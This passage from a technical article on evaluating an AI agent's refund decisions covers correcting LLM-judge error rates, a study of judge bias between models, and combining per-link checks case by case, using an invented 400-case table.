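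But hand-labeling 200 randomly chosen cases could estimate the fault rate directly, with an interval of about 9% to 19%. For this checker, the simpler method is more precise. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they compared on a benchmark of human preferences, though a judge with correction did better on an easier benchmark. Even when hand labels give a better estimate of the overall rate, the checker can find individual faults among the thousands of cases nobody reads.

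The correction works badly when D and F are close, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. It can also fail when a team reuses error rates measured on another agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

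A method that used separate hand labels for each model correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated the lead, putting it at 14.9 points. A team should therefore remeasure the checker's error rates whenever it changes the agent's model, even if the checker stays the same. It also shouldn't correct its results using error rates measured on planted faults, since an inflated detection rate makes the estimated fault rate too low.

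### Joining the links case by case

Suppose each of the three links passes in 90% of cases. The whole chain could pass in anywhere from 70% of cases, if every failure falls in a different case, to 90%, if the same cases fail at every link. Independent failures would give 0.9³, or about 73%, but failures in an agent's chain are often related. The team can't work out the chain's pass rate from the three separate rates, so it has to run all three checks on the same cases and store the verdicts in one row per case.

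Here are invented results for 400 refund cases. Each link passes in exactly 360 of them:

| Links that fail | Cases |
|---|---|
| None | 312 |
| Grounding only | 24 |
| Decision alignment only | 14 |
| Message faithfulness only | 22 |
| Grounding and decision alignment | 10 |
| Grounding and message faithfulness | 2 |
| Decision alignment and message faithfulness | 12 |
| All three | 4 |

In the table, the whole chain passes in 312 of 400 cases, or 78%. Twelve cases fail in both the decision and the message but not in the evidence, so a developer might begin repairs by looking for a fault in the step that writes both.

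Averaging the links would hide some of these failures. A case that scores 100, 100 and 0 averages 67, even though the customer may have received a false promise. To address this problem in a weighted average of ten scores, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if any of three critical scores falls below 30. For a chain of three links, it is simpler to count the case as failed if any link fails. Cases with missing records should have their own row, because dropping them would make the chain look better than it is if records tend to go missing when something has gone wrong.

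False alarms also accumulate across the checks. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 10% of sound cases, between 10% and 30% of fully sound cases will receive at least one flag, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. The team therefore needs to hand-label whole cases as well as single links to measure the detection and false alarm rates of the combined verdict.
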